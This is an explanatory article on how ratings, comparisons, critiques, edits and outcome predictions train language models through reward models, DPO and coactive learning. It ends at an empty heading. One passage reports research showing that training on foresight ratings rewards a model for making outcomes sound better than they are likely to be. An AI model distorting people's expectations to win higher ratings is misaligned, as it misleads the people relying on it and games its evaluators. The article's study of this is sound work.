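# Ratings, outcome predictions, critiques and edits as human feedback on AI outputs

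## The feedback formats and how each one trains a model

Human feedback is information that people give about an AI system's outputs to help developers improve it. A person may choose the better of two answers, score a single answer, describe what is wrong with it, correct it, or forecast what will happen if somebody acts on it. The kind of response a person gives is called the feedback format. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, depend on such judgments because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback for text-generating systems, treats feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a number, an ordering or a piece of prose. The type of result determines which training methods a developer can use.

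### One refund request, seven records

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund because her kettle stopped working after five weeks. The shop refunds faulty goods only after the customer returns them, and the payment takes up to ten working days. An AI model drafts two replies, and an employee looks at them before one goes out.

Draft A: "I'm so sorry about your kettle! Your refund is on its way and will reach you within two days."

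Draft B: "Please return the kettle with the attached label. We will refund the full price within ten working days of receiving it."

Draft A is warm and wrong. Draft B is right and rather curt.

| Format | What the employee does | Record, stored with the customer's message |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt | Draft B preferred, draft A rejected |
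| Absolute rating | Scores one output on a fixed scale | Draft A, 3 out of 5 |
| Critique | Writes what is good or bad in an output | Draft A, "Friendly, but we can't pay in two days, and she has to send the kettle back first" |
| Marked span | Highlights a good or faulty stretch without rewriting it | Draft A, "within two days", faulty |
| Edit | Changes the output into a corrected version | Draft A, and "I'm so sorry about your kettle! Once you have returned it with the attached label, your refund will reach you within ten working days." |
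| Outcome prediction | States in advance how likely some result is if the shop uses the output | Draft A, "she will write again to complain within two weeks", 70% |
| Hindsight rating | Scores the output after seeing a real or simulated result | Draft A, "she wrote on day four to ask where her money was", 1 out of 5 |

A form with a numeric scale can record a comparison rather than a rating. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". This records both which output the annotator preferred and how strongly, but developers often keep only the winner. Some also use the strength. According to Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, the training method for Meta's Llama 2 chat models required a wider gap between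 two outputs' scores when annotators had marked a stronger preference. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated output for a prompt with a lower-rated one.

### The forecast inside a rating

An employee who gives draft A a 4 because "this looks useful" is usually guessing that the customer will read the reply and be satisfied, though that guess is only implicit in the rating. Most helpfulness scores involve a forecast like this, although scores for spelling or politeness don't need one.

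*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the foresight value of an exchange with an AI system as the benefit a person expects from it, given what they believe once the exchange is over. The system's own words have shaped those beliefs. An employee who does not know the shop's payment times reads "within two days", expects the customer to be happy and scores the draft highly. The paper warns that training on such scores gives a model an incentive to make outcomes sound better than they are likely to be.

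An outcome prediction states the guess implicit in a rating as a named event with a deadline and a probability, so it can turn out right or wrong. A hindsight rating requires no guess, because the person sees the result before rating. Liang and colleagues simulated the result with a language model that did not see the assistant's reply, so the assistant could not gain by distorting expectations. Their evaluators compared two exchanges after seeing how each had ended. Hindsight concerns when people judge, so it can be combined with either scores or choices. In ordinary use, the shop sends only one draft, so the result of the other stays unknown.

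### From choices and scores to a reward model

No company can have people judge every chatbot output, so developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from a limited set of human judgments to score new outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes three usual phases. Developers first train a language model on good example answers, then collect comparisons of its outputs and fit the reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the scores.

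The step from choices to scores normally rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two drafts. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers B:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which is large when the observed choice was improbable under the current scores:

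loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives draft B a score of 1 and draft A a score of 0, the formula puts the chance that the employee chooses B at 73%, and the loss when that happens is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31, so training corrects the model more. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the chance nor the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons can identify only differences between rewards. The record of the choice is the same whether draft B is excellent or merely less bad than draft A.

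The formula alone makes a mistaken choice almost impossible when the gap in scores is wide, but tired annotators still make such mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which established this way of training, therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

With absolute ratings, the reward model predicts the score directly, and the loss is the squared error, (predicted score − human score)². A prediction of 4.5 for a draft that the employee rated 3 gives a loss of 2.25. If a colleague rates the same draft 4, the prediction with the smallest total loss is the average, 3.5. This method assumes that the gap between 1 and 2 equals the gap between 4 and 5, and that one person's 3 is equal to another's. Both assumptions may be false.

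Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training produces y, and p₀ is the same probability for the model before this training began. The second term penalizes drift from that starting model, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those people judged. Without it, training can lead the model to produce odd outputs that score well but that people would not like.

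Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without changing the language model. The language model writes n drafts for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. Fernandes and colleagues cite evidence that this can match reinforcement learning in quality, though it also exploits the reward model's errors to a similar degree. It saves the compute needed to train the language model further, but uses more for every reply because each one requires n drafts.

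### What an edit can train

The simplest way to use an edit is to train the model to imitate the edited text, which a person was willing to send. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes that text more probable by minimising −log p(y′ | x), where x is the prompt and y′ is the edited text. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), imitation copies behaviour that people like without representing the aim behind it, whereas RLHF aims to infer that goal and pursue it.

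The same record also holds a preference, because the employee changed draft A into something better. Jiang and colleagues accordingly class editing as a special case of pairwise comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of this kind without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective above and show that its best solution ties reward to probability: the reward of an output equals β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, that quantity cancels, since both outputs answer the same prompt. With the edit y′ as the preferred text and the original y as the rejected one, the loss becomes

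loss = −log σ( β log[p(y′ | x) / p₀(y′ | x)] − β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] )

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the edited reply about twenty times as likely as before and draft A about one-seventh as likely. The loss then falls to about 0.47. Each training step raises the probability of the edited reply and lowers that of the original, with the strongest effect on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Both texts open with the same apology about the kettle, so its contributions cancel and the loss depends only on what follows. SFT, by contrast, reinforces the whole edited reply, including the apology.

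Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare imitating edits (SFT) with using them as preference pairs (DPO), and add a third use. They argue that imitation goes wrong when users only partly repair a draft, because the model then learns to copy mediocre text. DPO requires only that the edit be better than the draft. Its pairs are unusual, though, because a person wrote one of the two texts, whereas ordinary comparison data pair two model outputs. The third use treats the amount of editing as a cost. A program counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between draft and edit, a cost model learns by squared error to predict that count for new drafts, and reinforcement learning favours drafts with a low predicted cost. A draft that the user leaves unchanged has a cost of zero and provides no pair for DPO, but SFT and the cost model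 can both learn from it.

Edits can also train a conventional reward model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) applied the Bradley–Terry loss to corrections of simulated robots and cars, treating the corrected behaviour as preferred to the original. A program generated all the corrections, so the work demonstrates the method but doesn't show how well it would work with human corrections.

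### Critiques, marked spans and outcomes

A critique such as "we can't pay in two days" usually needs an intermediate step before training, because it is neither a score nor a text to imitate. Most often, a language model receives the customer's message, draft A and the critique, and writes a revised draft. The revision then replaces the human edit, either for SFT or as the preferred half of a DPO pair. Fernandes and colleagues describe a version from 2022 and 2023 in which Scheurer and colleagues had a model write several revisions for each critique, ranked them by a similarity measure and fine-tuned the model on the best. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses revision in reinforcement learning. The model answers once, a judge returns a score and a written comment, and the model answers again with the comment in view. Training uses both answers so that the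 model also improves on prompts that come without a comment. In either method, the revising model can introduce new faults. For example, it might remove the false deadline from draft A but add a discount that the shop doesn't offer.

A marked span shows where a fault is but doesn't supply a replacement. A developer can penalize the words "within two days" and leave the apology untouched, whereas a low overall rating would count against every word of the reply. Jiang and colleagues describe reward models that score a text segment by segment, with separate scores for relevance and factual accuracy. Professional translators have long evaluated machine translation by marking error spans and labeling each with a type and severity. In 2023, Fernandes and colleagues still listed such marks among the formats that nobody had fully exploited for training.

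An outcome prediction can be used in training much like a rating. A model learns to predict how likely a complaint is, given the message and the draft. It learns first from the employees' forecasts and later from what customers did, with a complaint recorded as 1 and silence as 0. Drafts with a low predicted chance of complaint earn a high reward. Hindsight ratings use the same squared-error loss as other ratings, and hindsight comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model.

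### Measures of agreement and quality

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. It handles any number of raters and several kinds of scale. The correction for chance matters a great deal when there are only two possible answers, because coin tosses would agree about half the time. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had two people judge the same 50 pairs of summaries. The two judges agreed on 60% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa (a related measure for two raters) of 0.21. On 50 pairs of chatbot replies, the same two people agreed on 80%, with a kappa of 0.58.

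BLEU scores a machine translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. It costs little to run and is repeatable, but it gives lower scores to good translations that use different words. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many pairwise results into one scale, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Christiano and colleagues liken their reward scores to Elo points because a difference in either corresponds to a probability of winning.

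### Four questions for every format

The feedback formats differ in how much information they give the model. The choice of draft B doesn't show whether the employee disliked the false promise in draft A or its exclamation mark. The critique gives the reason, and the edit provides the missing words.

Two employees may agree that B is better and still disagree on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. Published work often doesn't report how consistently people give this feedback. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

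The cost of collecting feedback includes a competent judge's wages for the time spent reading the outputs and responding. An edit takes longer than a click, but Misra and colleagues note that people who use a writing assistant correct its drafts for their own purposes, without having to be paid.

The formats differ in what the feedback can be checked against. After two weeks, anyone can check the 70% forecast of a complaint against what happened, and a colleague can check the edit against the shop's refund policy, but a rating of 3 can only be compared with other ratings.

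*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes finer distinctions, condensing the literature into seven criteria: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, independence from context, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Precision covers both accuracy and consistency. For the refund replies, it is useful to separate the two, because two employees who both believe in the two-day payment will give consistent but inaccurate feedback.

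### Why comparisons became the usual format, and what has changed by 2026

Researchers adopted comparisons for RLHF largely because they were convenient. Christiano and colleagues chose them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing two short clips of a simulated robot than when scoring them. Each choice took three to five seconds, and about 900 of them, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. When researchers applied the method to language, another reason was that most people can tell the better of two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to go beyond imitating human-written answers, and add that it is hard to name a single correct reply when tone or tact matters. These reasons don't show that a comparison teaches a model more than a rating of the same drafts.

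By 2026, human judgment is one of several sources of training signal. With AI feedback, a language model compares or criticises outputs in place of a person. With automatically checked rewards, a program tests the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. A program could check that a reply about a refund gives the right deadline, but it could hardly check that the apology is appropriate.

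Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 study, and that an AI-generated one costs one to two cents. They trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on each kind. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-labelled data worked at least as well as the human data. Human data worked better on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, it never worked as well as AI-labelled data. A language model judged all these results, and this may favour models trained on another language model's labels, although its judgments matched those of the two human annotators in 66% to 78% of cases.

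Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF now skip human preference data, and that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public. Where companies still pay for human work, much of it is writing prompts and doing tasks at the edge of what models can do. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their own jobs to AI models. Written feedback is also becoming more common, and much of it is generated by machines. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that the difficulty will shift from producing such feedback to verifying it.

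## Theory of ratings and comparisons

### How much one label can carry

In information theory, a label with m possible values carries at most log₂(m) bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A choice between two drafts therefore carries at most 1 bit, a five-point rating 2.32 bits, and a full ranking of four drafts, which has 24 possible orders, 4.58 bits.

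Real labels fall short of these limits. An employee who gives 60% of drafts a 4, 20% a 5, 15% a 3, 3% a 2 and 2% a 1 conveys at most 1.58 bits per rating, because anyone could guess most of her scores in advance. Random mistakes cost more. If a person picks the wrong draft in a fraction e of two-way choices, each choice carries at most this many bits:

1 + e log₂(e) + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Each choice conveys 0.53 bits when one choice in ten is wrong and about 0.19 bits when one in four is. At the higher error rate, it takes more than five choices to convey as much information as one error-free choice.

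A ranking of four drafts can also be split into six pairs, but these carry less than six bits of information because some results follow from others. OpenAI split rankings this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that training on the separate pairs and training on the whole ranking both arrive at the right rewards as data grow, provided that the rankings follow an extended Bradley–Terry model. Training on whole rankings gives more precise estimates from the same data.

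A rating can carry more bits than a comparison but fewer about quality, because some of its bits may describe the rater. Suppose Anna gives good replies a 4 and poor ones a 3, while Ben gives them a 3 and a 2. Half the replies are good, and each rater scores half of the good replies and half of the poor ones. The scores 4, 3 and 2 then occur 25%, 50% and 25% of the time, so a score carries 1.5 bits. If the rater isn't recorded, only half a bit is about quality, because a 3 could mean a good reply rated by Ben or a poor one rated by Anna. If either rater instead compares a good reply with a poor one, the choice carries a full bit about which is better.

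*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports that direct choices in seven crowdsourcing tasks contained fewer errors than orderings derived from scores. People apparently don't compare items by first scoring each one and then checking which score is higher. The paper points out that a developer who prefers scores because a program can always convert them into comparisons is assuming that people do compare this way.

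### What the labels leave open

However many comparisons a developer collects, they identify only differences between rewards, so the overall level of the rewards for each prompt remains arbitrary. This doesn't matter when the shop picks among drafts for one customer. But it does if the shop wants to send a draft automatically whenever its score passes some threshold, since the same score may mean a good reply to one customer and a poor reply to another. Zhu and colleagues obtain a unique solution by requiring the reward model's parameters to sum to zero, but this convention adds no information about quality.

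Ratings do fix a level, but only on the rater's own scale. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate the two refund drafts:

| Rater | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 |

The drafts may deserve 3 and 4, with Ben a point too strict, or 2 and 3, with Anna a point too generous. More ratings from the same two people can't show which is true. In both cases, draft B is one point better. But if Anna rates only draft A and Ben rates only draft B, both drafts get a 3, and a model trained on the raw scores learns that the false promise is as good as the correct reply. If Ben were two points stricter than Anna, draft A would get the higher score.

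One remedy is to subtract each person's average score. With the full table, Anna's and Ben's scores both become −0.5 and +0.5. But this also removes the overall level of the scores, which was the advantage of ratings over comparisons. If Ben received worse drafts, it also removes the real difference in quality as if it were due to his strictness. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers raters whose scales differ in arbitrary ways, so subtraction cannot align them. One approach it describes is to keep only the order of each person's scores, which provides no information when each person has scored a single item.

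Comparisons also don't show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that improves the style on two. The second model wins two comparisons to one. They prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always select the developer's preferred model. The Bradley–Terry formula does infer strength of preference from how often people choose one output over another, but people can choose almost unanimously against a harmless spelling mistake, just as they can against a medical error. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each output.

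The proof matters only when a model can't give its best reply to every prompt at once and so must trade some replies off against others. Such trade-offs do seem to occur. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start. To address this, they had five annotators state how much they would pay for the better reply in more than 25,000 pairs, which the annotators said took 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. However, that test favours a model trained on the same kind of number, and the payments were hypothetical. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) also finds that even modest numerical signals can greatly reduce the information lost in comparisons, but leaves open how to calibrate them.

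### Choices that no set of scores can explain

The results so far assume that people's choices reflect a hidden score for each reply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop this assumption and start from how often one reply beats another in the data. They prove that Bradley–Terry training fits scores whose predicted win rates are as close as possible to the observed ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If some set of scores reproduces the win rates exactly, enough data and a flexible enough model will recover those rates. Otherwise, the result is a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer collected.

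Suppose 60% of customers prefer a brief reply to a friendly one, 60% prefer the friendly reply to a detailed one, and 60% prefer the detailed reply to the brief one. No set of scores can produce this cycle. If every pair appears equally often in the training data, the model learns the same score for all three replies and predicts 50% for each choice. If the developer never compares the brief reply with the detailed one, the model can fit the other two results perfectly. It then predicts that 69% of customers prefer the brief reply to the detailed one, when only 40% do.

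Pukdee and colleagues identify one way to guarantee a fit, which is to collect the preferred and rejected replies to each prompt from two independent sources. A developer can do this by having one generator write good replies and another write bad ones. A human edit doesn't meet this condition, because the employee writes it in response to the draft. Pukdee and colleagues also show that learning takes less data when the rewards are further apart and when the comparisons are well connected. If annotators compare formal replies only with each other, and friendly replies only with each other, the data can't show which group is better.

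### Do comparisons need less data?

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why comparisons had worked better than ratings in practice. In a contextual bandit, a prompt arrives, the system picks one output and receives a reward, and the choice has no effect on the next prompt. The system learns from a fixed set of n past labels. Ji and colleagues measure its suboptimality, the average reward it loses compared with always picking the best output.

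In one model of ratings, an output with true reward r receives the rating h(r, ε), where ε is random noise. The average rating, h̄(r), may distort the scale but must be higher for better outputs. For example, if h̄(r) = r² for rewards between 0 and 1, true rewards of 0 and 0.1 become average ratings of 0 and 0.01. This gap is one-tenth as wide, so with noise of a fixed size it takes 100 times as many ratings to detect. Comparisons in the model follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the undistorted true rewards.

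| Type of label | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Squared scale, past data cover all outputs evenly | In the worst case, suboptimality falls no faster than n^(−1/4) |
| Ratings | Past data cover only the best outputs reliably, noise has heavy tails of unknown shape | A cautious standard algorithm may never reach the best choices |
| Comparisons | No bias, past data cover the best outputs | Suboptimality falls at about n^(−1/2) |
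| Both | One prompt, two outputs, the same bias in both formats | Ratings needed ÷ comparisons needed < 0.25σ² |

Halving the suboptimality takes four times as much data at the rate n^(−1/2) and sixteen times as much at n^(−1/4). Comparisons lose their advantage in the last row, where σ² is the variance of the rating noise and the distorted rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ratings need fewer labels whenever σ is 2 or less. Ji and colleagues infer that comparisons succeed in practice because people make them with less bias and noise. Their proofs don't establish this, since the result favouring comparisons assumes they are unbiased.

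The other results also depend heavily on their assumptions. The failure to converge requires noise with heavy tails, which cannot occur when scores are limited to 1 to 5. In the squared example, noise shrinks together with the reward, which should make poor drafts easier to tell apart and so counteract the slow rate. The bound for comparisons contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of prompt–output combinations. With rewards up to 1 and only 100 combinations, this factor is about 22,000, so the faster rate guarantees little for datasets of ordinary size. The assumption that every rating passes through the same distortion favours ratings. If Anna and Ben rate different drafts and distort their ratings differently, even the order of the drafts can be wrong.

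The last row depends most on the assumption about how reliably people choose between drafts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people prefer a perfect draft to a worthless one only 73% of the time. The formula sets the noise in comparisons, while the model allows rating noise of any size.

A rough calculation can compare n ratings with n comparisons for two drafts whose rewards differ by a small amount d. The rewards in the formula are multiplied by k, so a larger k means more reliable choices. If the ratings are split evenly between the drafts, the difference between their average scores is d, with a variance of 4σ²/n. In the comparisons, the better draft's share of wins exceeds one half by about kd/4, with a variance of 1/(4n). Dividing each squared difference by its variance gives nd²/(4σ²) for ratings and nk²d²/4 for comparisons, which are equal when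 σ = 1/k.

With k = 1, as in Ji and colleagues' model, ratings need fewer labels than comparisons unless the rating noise exceeds the full width of the scale. If people instead prefer the perfect draft 95% of the time, k is about 2.9, and comparisons need fewer labels once the rating noise exceeds about a third of the scale, or 1.4 points on a five-point form. These thresholds consider only the number of labels and ignore that a comparison requires reading two drafts.

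Shah and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion for estimating the quality of many items. In their model, the error for both formats shrinks at the same rate as labels accumulate and grows at the same rate with the number of items. The better format therefore depends only on the noise in each and on how widely the items differ in quality, a rule that *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also derives. The 2014 bounds are too loose to show where one format becomes better than the other. When the noise in comparisons equals the largest distance of any item from average quality, they guarantee an advantage for comparisons only if rating noise is about 100 times as large. The 2014 paper more usefully recommends collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing a format.

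### Graded preferences, ties and finer scales

The developers of Meta's Llama 3 models had annotators grade their preferences at four strengths, but merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose using every grade by turning it into a number z: for example, 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The loss then becomes

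loss = −z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

σ is again the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. A tie moves the two scores closer together. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with two-way labels. Lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee that what the model learned will hold for new data.

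The proof assumes that the average label matches the share of the population that prefers output A. If 80% prefer it, a form with a tie option might draw 60% "A is better" and 40% "same". If some annotators click "same" to save effort and the split becomes 50–50, the average falls to 0.75 and the guarantee no longer applies. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the output. The wording alone doesn't determine the percentage, since their five-level simulation uses 80% for the intermediate grade and the plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* for the ICML 2025 conference gives 60% as its example.

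In that simulation, a large reward model stood in for the population, and a program drew labels that satisfied the assumption. On a separate benchmark, a small Llama model judged 76.7% of pairs correctly when trained with two-way labels, 80.2% with a tie option and 81.0% with five levels. For a small Gemma model, the figures were 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%, so the tie option brought most of the gain. Changing the share of ties in the training data generally had smaller and less regular effects. However, training on ties alone failed completely, because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all outputs the same score.

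Finer scales can also help developers predict what a population thinks, if they do more than average the answers. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 had responded. To predict equally well, a trained model needed answers from about 54% fewer people than a simple average adjusted towards prior expectations. When the researchers converted the same answers to a five-point scale, the difference was 44%, and with two options it almost disappeared.

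The reason is that averaging ignores differences between scores that a trained model can use. To estimate how many people would score an item 3 or lower, averaging counts only the people in the sample who did, so it treats a 4 and an 11 alike. The result concerns attitudes, where people legitimately disagree, and doesn't show that an 11-point scale would improve judgments of whether a refund deadline is correct.

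### Every label as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a single model for all these formats. It treats any feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, even when the person never sees those options listed. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, translates each option into something the system could do. The probability of choosing option c is

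P(c) = exp(k r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(k r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

As before, k measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When the options are two drafts and k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. When an employee blocks a draft, the options are sending it and sending nothing. The options are less obvious for a thumbs-down. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so they treat a thumbs-down as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. The system has to guess what the employee expected. If she expected a flawless reply and the system assumes she expected an average one, it will judge a decent draft too harshly.

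Because every format provides evidence about the same reward, a system can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, and can work out which format to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations of good behaviour were best at first, and comparisons were better once the system roughly knew the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. With five labels of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards, because each one implies that the behaviour shown beats every alternative. With unlimited labels, comparisons ruled out more, because they can cover any pair of behaviours. This analysis assumes that people never choose the worse option.

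### Simulations with known rewards

In a simulated task, researchers know the true reward, so they can check how much a system learned from each feedback format. Metz and colleagues simulated six formats: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. The ten tasks included robot walking and motorway driving. For each format, a program produced 10,000 labels, which the researchers used to train a reward model and then an agent. They repeated this process with five datasets.

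Comparisons had no general advantage. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. But a "description" in this experiment was the average true reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions. People could hardly supply such a number, so the result is weak evidence about written critiques. The program also left out comparisons between nearly equal behaviours, which people would find hardest.

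*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a shared reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. For ratings, the method learns where the boundaries between scores lie instead of assuming they are evenly spaced. The results below are averages over ten runs, scaled so that 0 is the performance of random behaviour and 100 is that of an agent trained on the true reward.

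| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Demonstrations | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 80.4 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 58.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm) | 74.4 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
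| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 56.6 | 115.7 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The method received equal numbers of comparisons and ratings in each task, 64 on the grids and 256 elsewhere. Comparisons worked better on all three grids and ratings worked better on the other three tasks, so neither format was better in general, even with an idealised rater. The results in the last column benefit from more labels, since they use all the labels used in the other columns. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of labels constant, mixtures still matched or beat the best single format on the three control tasks. On the grids, one informative format often did better than a mixture.

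They also tested what happens when the method's estimate of the rater's noise is wrong or the labels contain extra errors. With ratings alone, the method kept 72% of its original performance on the cliff grid and 51% on the sparse-reward grid. With comparisons alone, it kept 79% and 25%. With all four formats, a fault in the ratings, comparisons or stops reduced performance by at most 10%, but faulty demonstrations cut it to between 38% and 50%.

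These errors came from a program that knew the true reward and followed a simple rule for distorting its answers. Human errors can have a common cause, such as the employees' shared belief in the two-day payment. Such an error affects all the formats, so combining them won't correct it. A program also can't show how long people take over each format, how soon they tire, or whether Anna and Ben understand the scale the same way.

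## Theory of learning from edits

People who compare or rate texts can judge only what the system has already written, whereas an edit can add something new. For example, if no draft mentions the return label, choosing between drafts can't teach the model to mention it, but an employee can type it in. Employees usually stop editing once a reply is good enough to send, so a theory of learning from edits has to allow for edits that improve a draft without making it the best possible reply.

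### Corrections that need only be improvements

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) develops a theory of learning from edits. In coactive learning, the system shows an output y, the user returns a somewhat better output y′, and the system updates before the next prompt without ever receiving a score. The aim is low average regret, where the regret on one prompt is the reward of the best possible output, y*, minus the reward of the output shown.

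How fast the system learns depends on how much users improve what they see. Feedback is α-informative if

r(y′) − r(y) ≥ α [r(y*) − r(y)] − ξ

Here r is the user's own reward, which the system can't observe, and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. The slack ξ is zero or positive and allows for exceptions. Suppose a draft is worth 0.4 and the best reply 1. With α = 0.5 and no slack, the edited reply must be worth at least 0.7. If the employee accidentally lowers the draft's value to 0.3, that edit needs a slack of 0.4.

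The basic algorithm describes each output by a list of features, such as its length or its number of exclamation marks, and scores it by a weighted sum. It shows the output with the highest score. After an edit, it adds the features of y′ to the weights and subtracts those of y, so when a user deletes one exclamation mark, the weight on exclamation marks falls by one. If the user's true reward is also a weighted sum of these features, then after n rounds

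average regret ≤ (average ξ)/α + 2RW/(α√n)

where R is the greatest length of any feature list, treated as a vector, and W is the length of the vector of true weights. The proof rests on two facts. Each edit increases the match between the learned and true weights (their dot product) by exactly the reward that the user added. But the learned weights can't grow longer than 2R√n, because the system always showed the output it scored highest, so no edit simply reinforced what the weights already favoured. The total improvement is therefore at most 2RW√n. Without slack, the total regret is at most 1/α times as large.

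If RW = 1, which puts all rewards between −1 and 1, then 10,000 edits with α = 0.5 limit the average regret to 0.04. With α = 0.1, the limit is 0.2, and bringing it down to 0.04 would take 25 times as many edits. An average slack of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the limit at α = 0.5, however many edits there are.

No algorithm can beat the 1/√n rate in general, even if users always return the best output. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a series of prompts that each depend on a different feature, so that nothing learned from one helps with the next. Their later paper, *Coactive Learning* (2015), reaches the faster rate of log(n)/n for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

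The theory is useful only if people's corrections are usually improvements. The 2012 paper tested this with Google searches by 16 students. It counted clicks as an edit that moves the clicked results to the top of the list. According to five assessors' relevance rankings, the new list was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. Most of the ties were lists that hadn't changed. The clicks remained accurate even for students who had received the results in reverse order. Unlike reordering a list, though, rewriting a reply can introduce a false statement.

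### Coactive learning with language models

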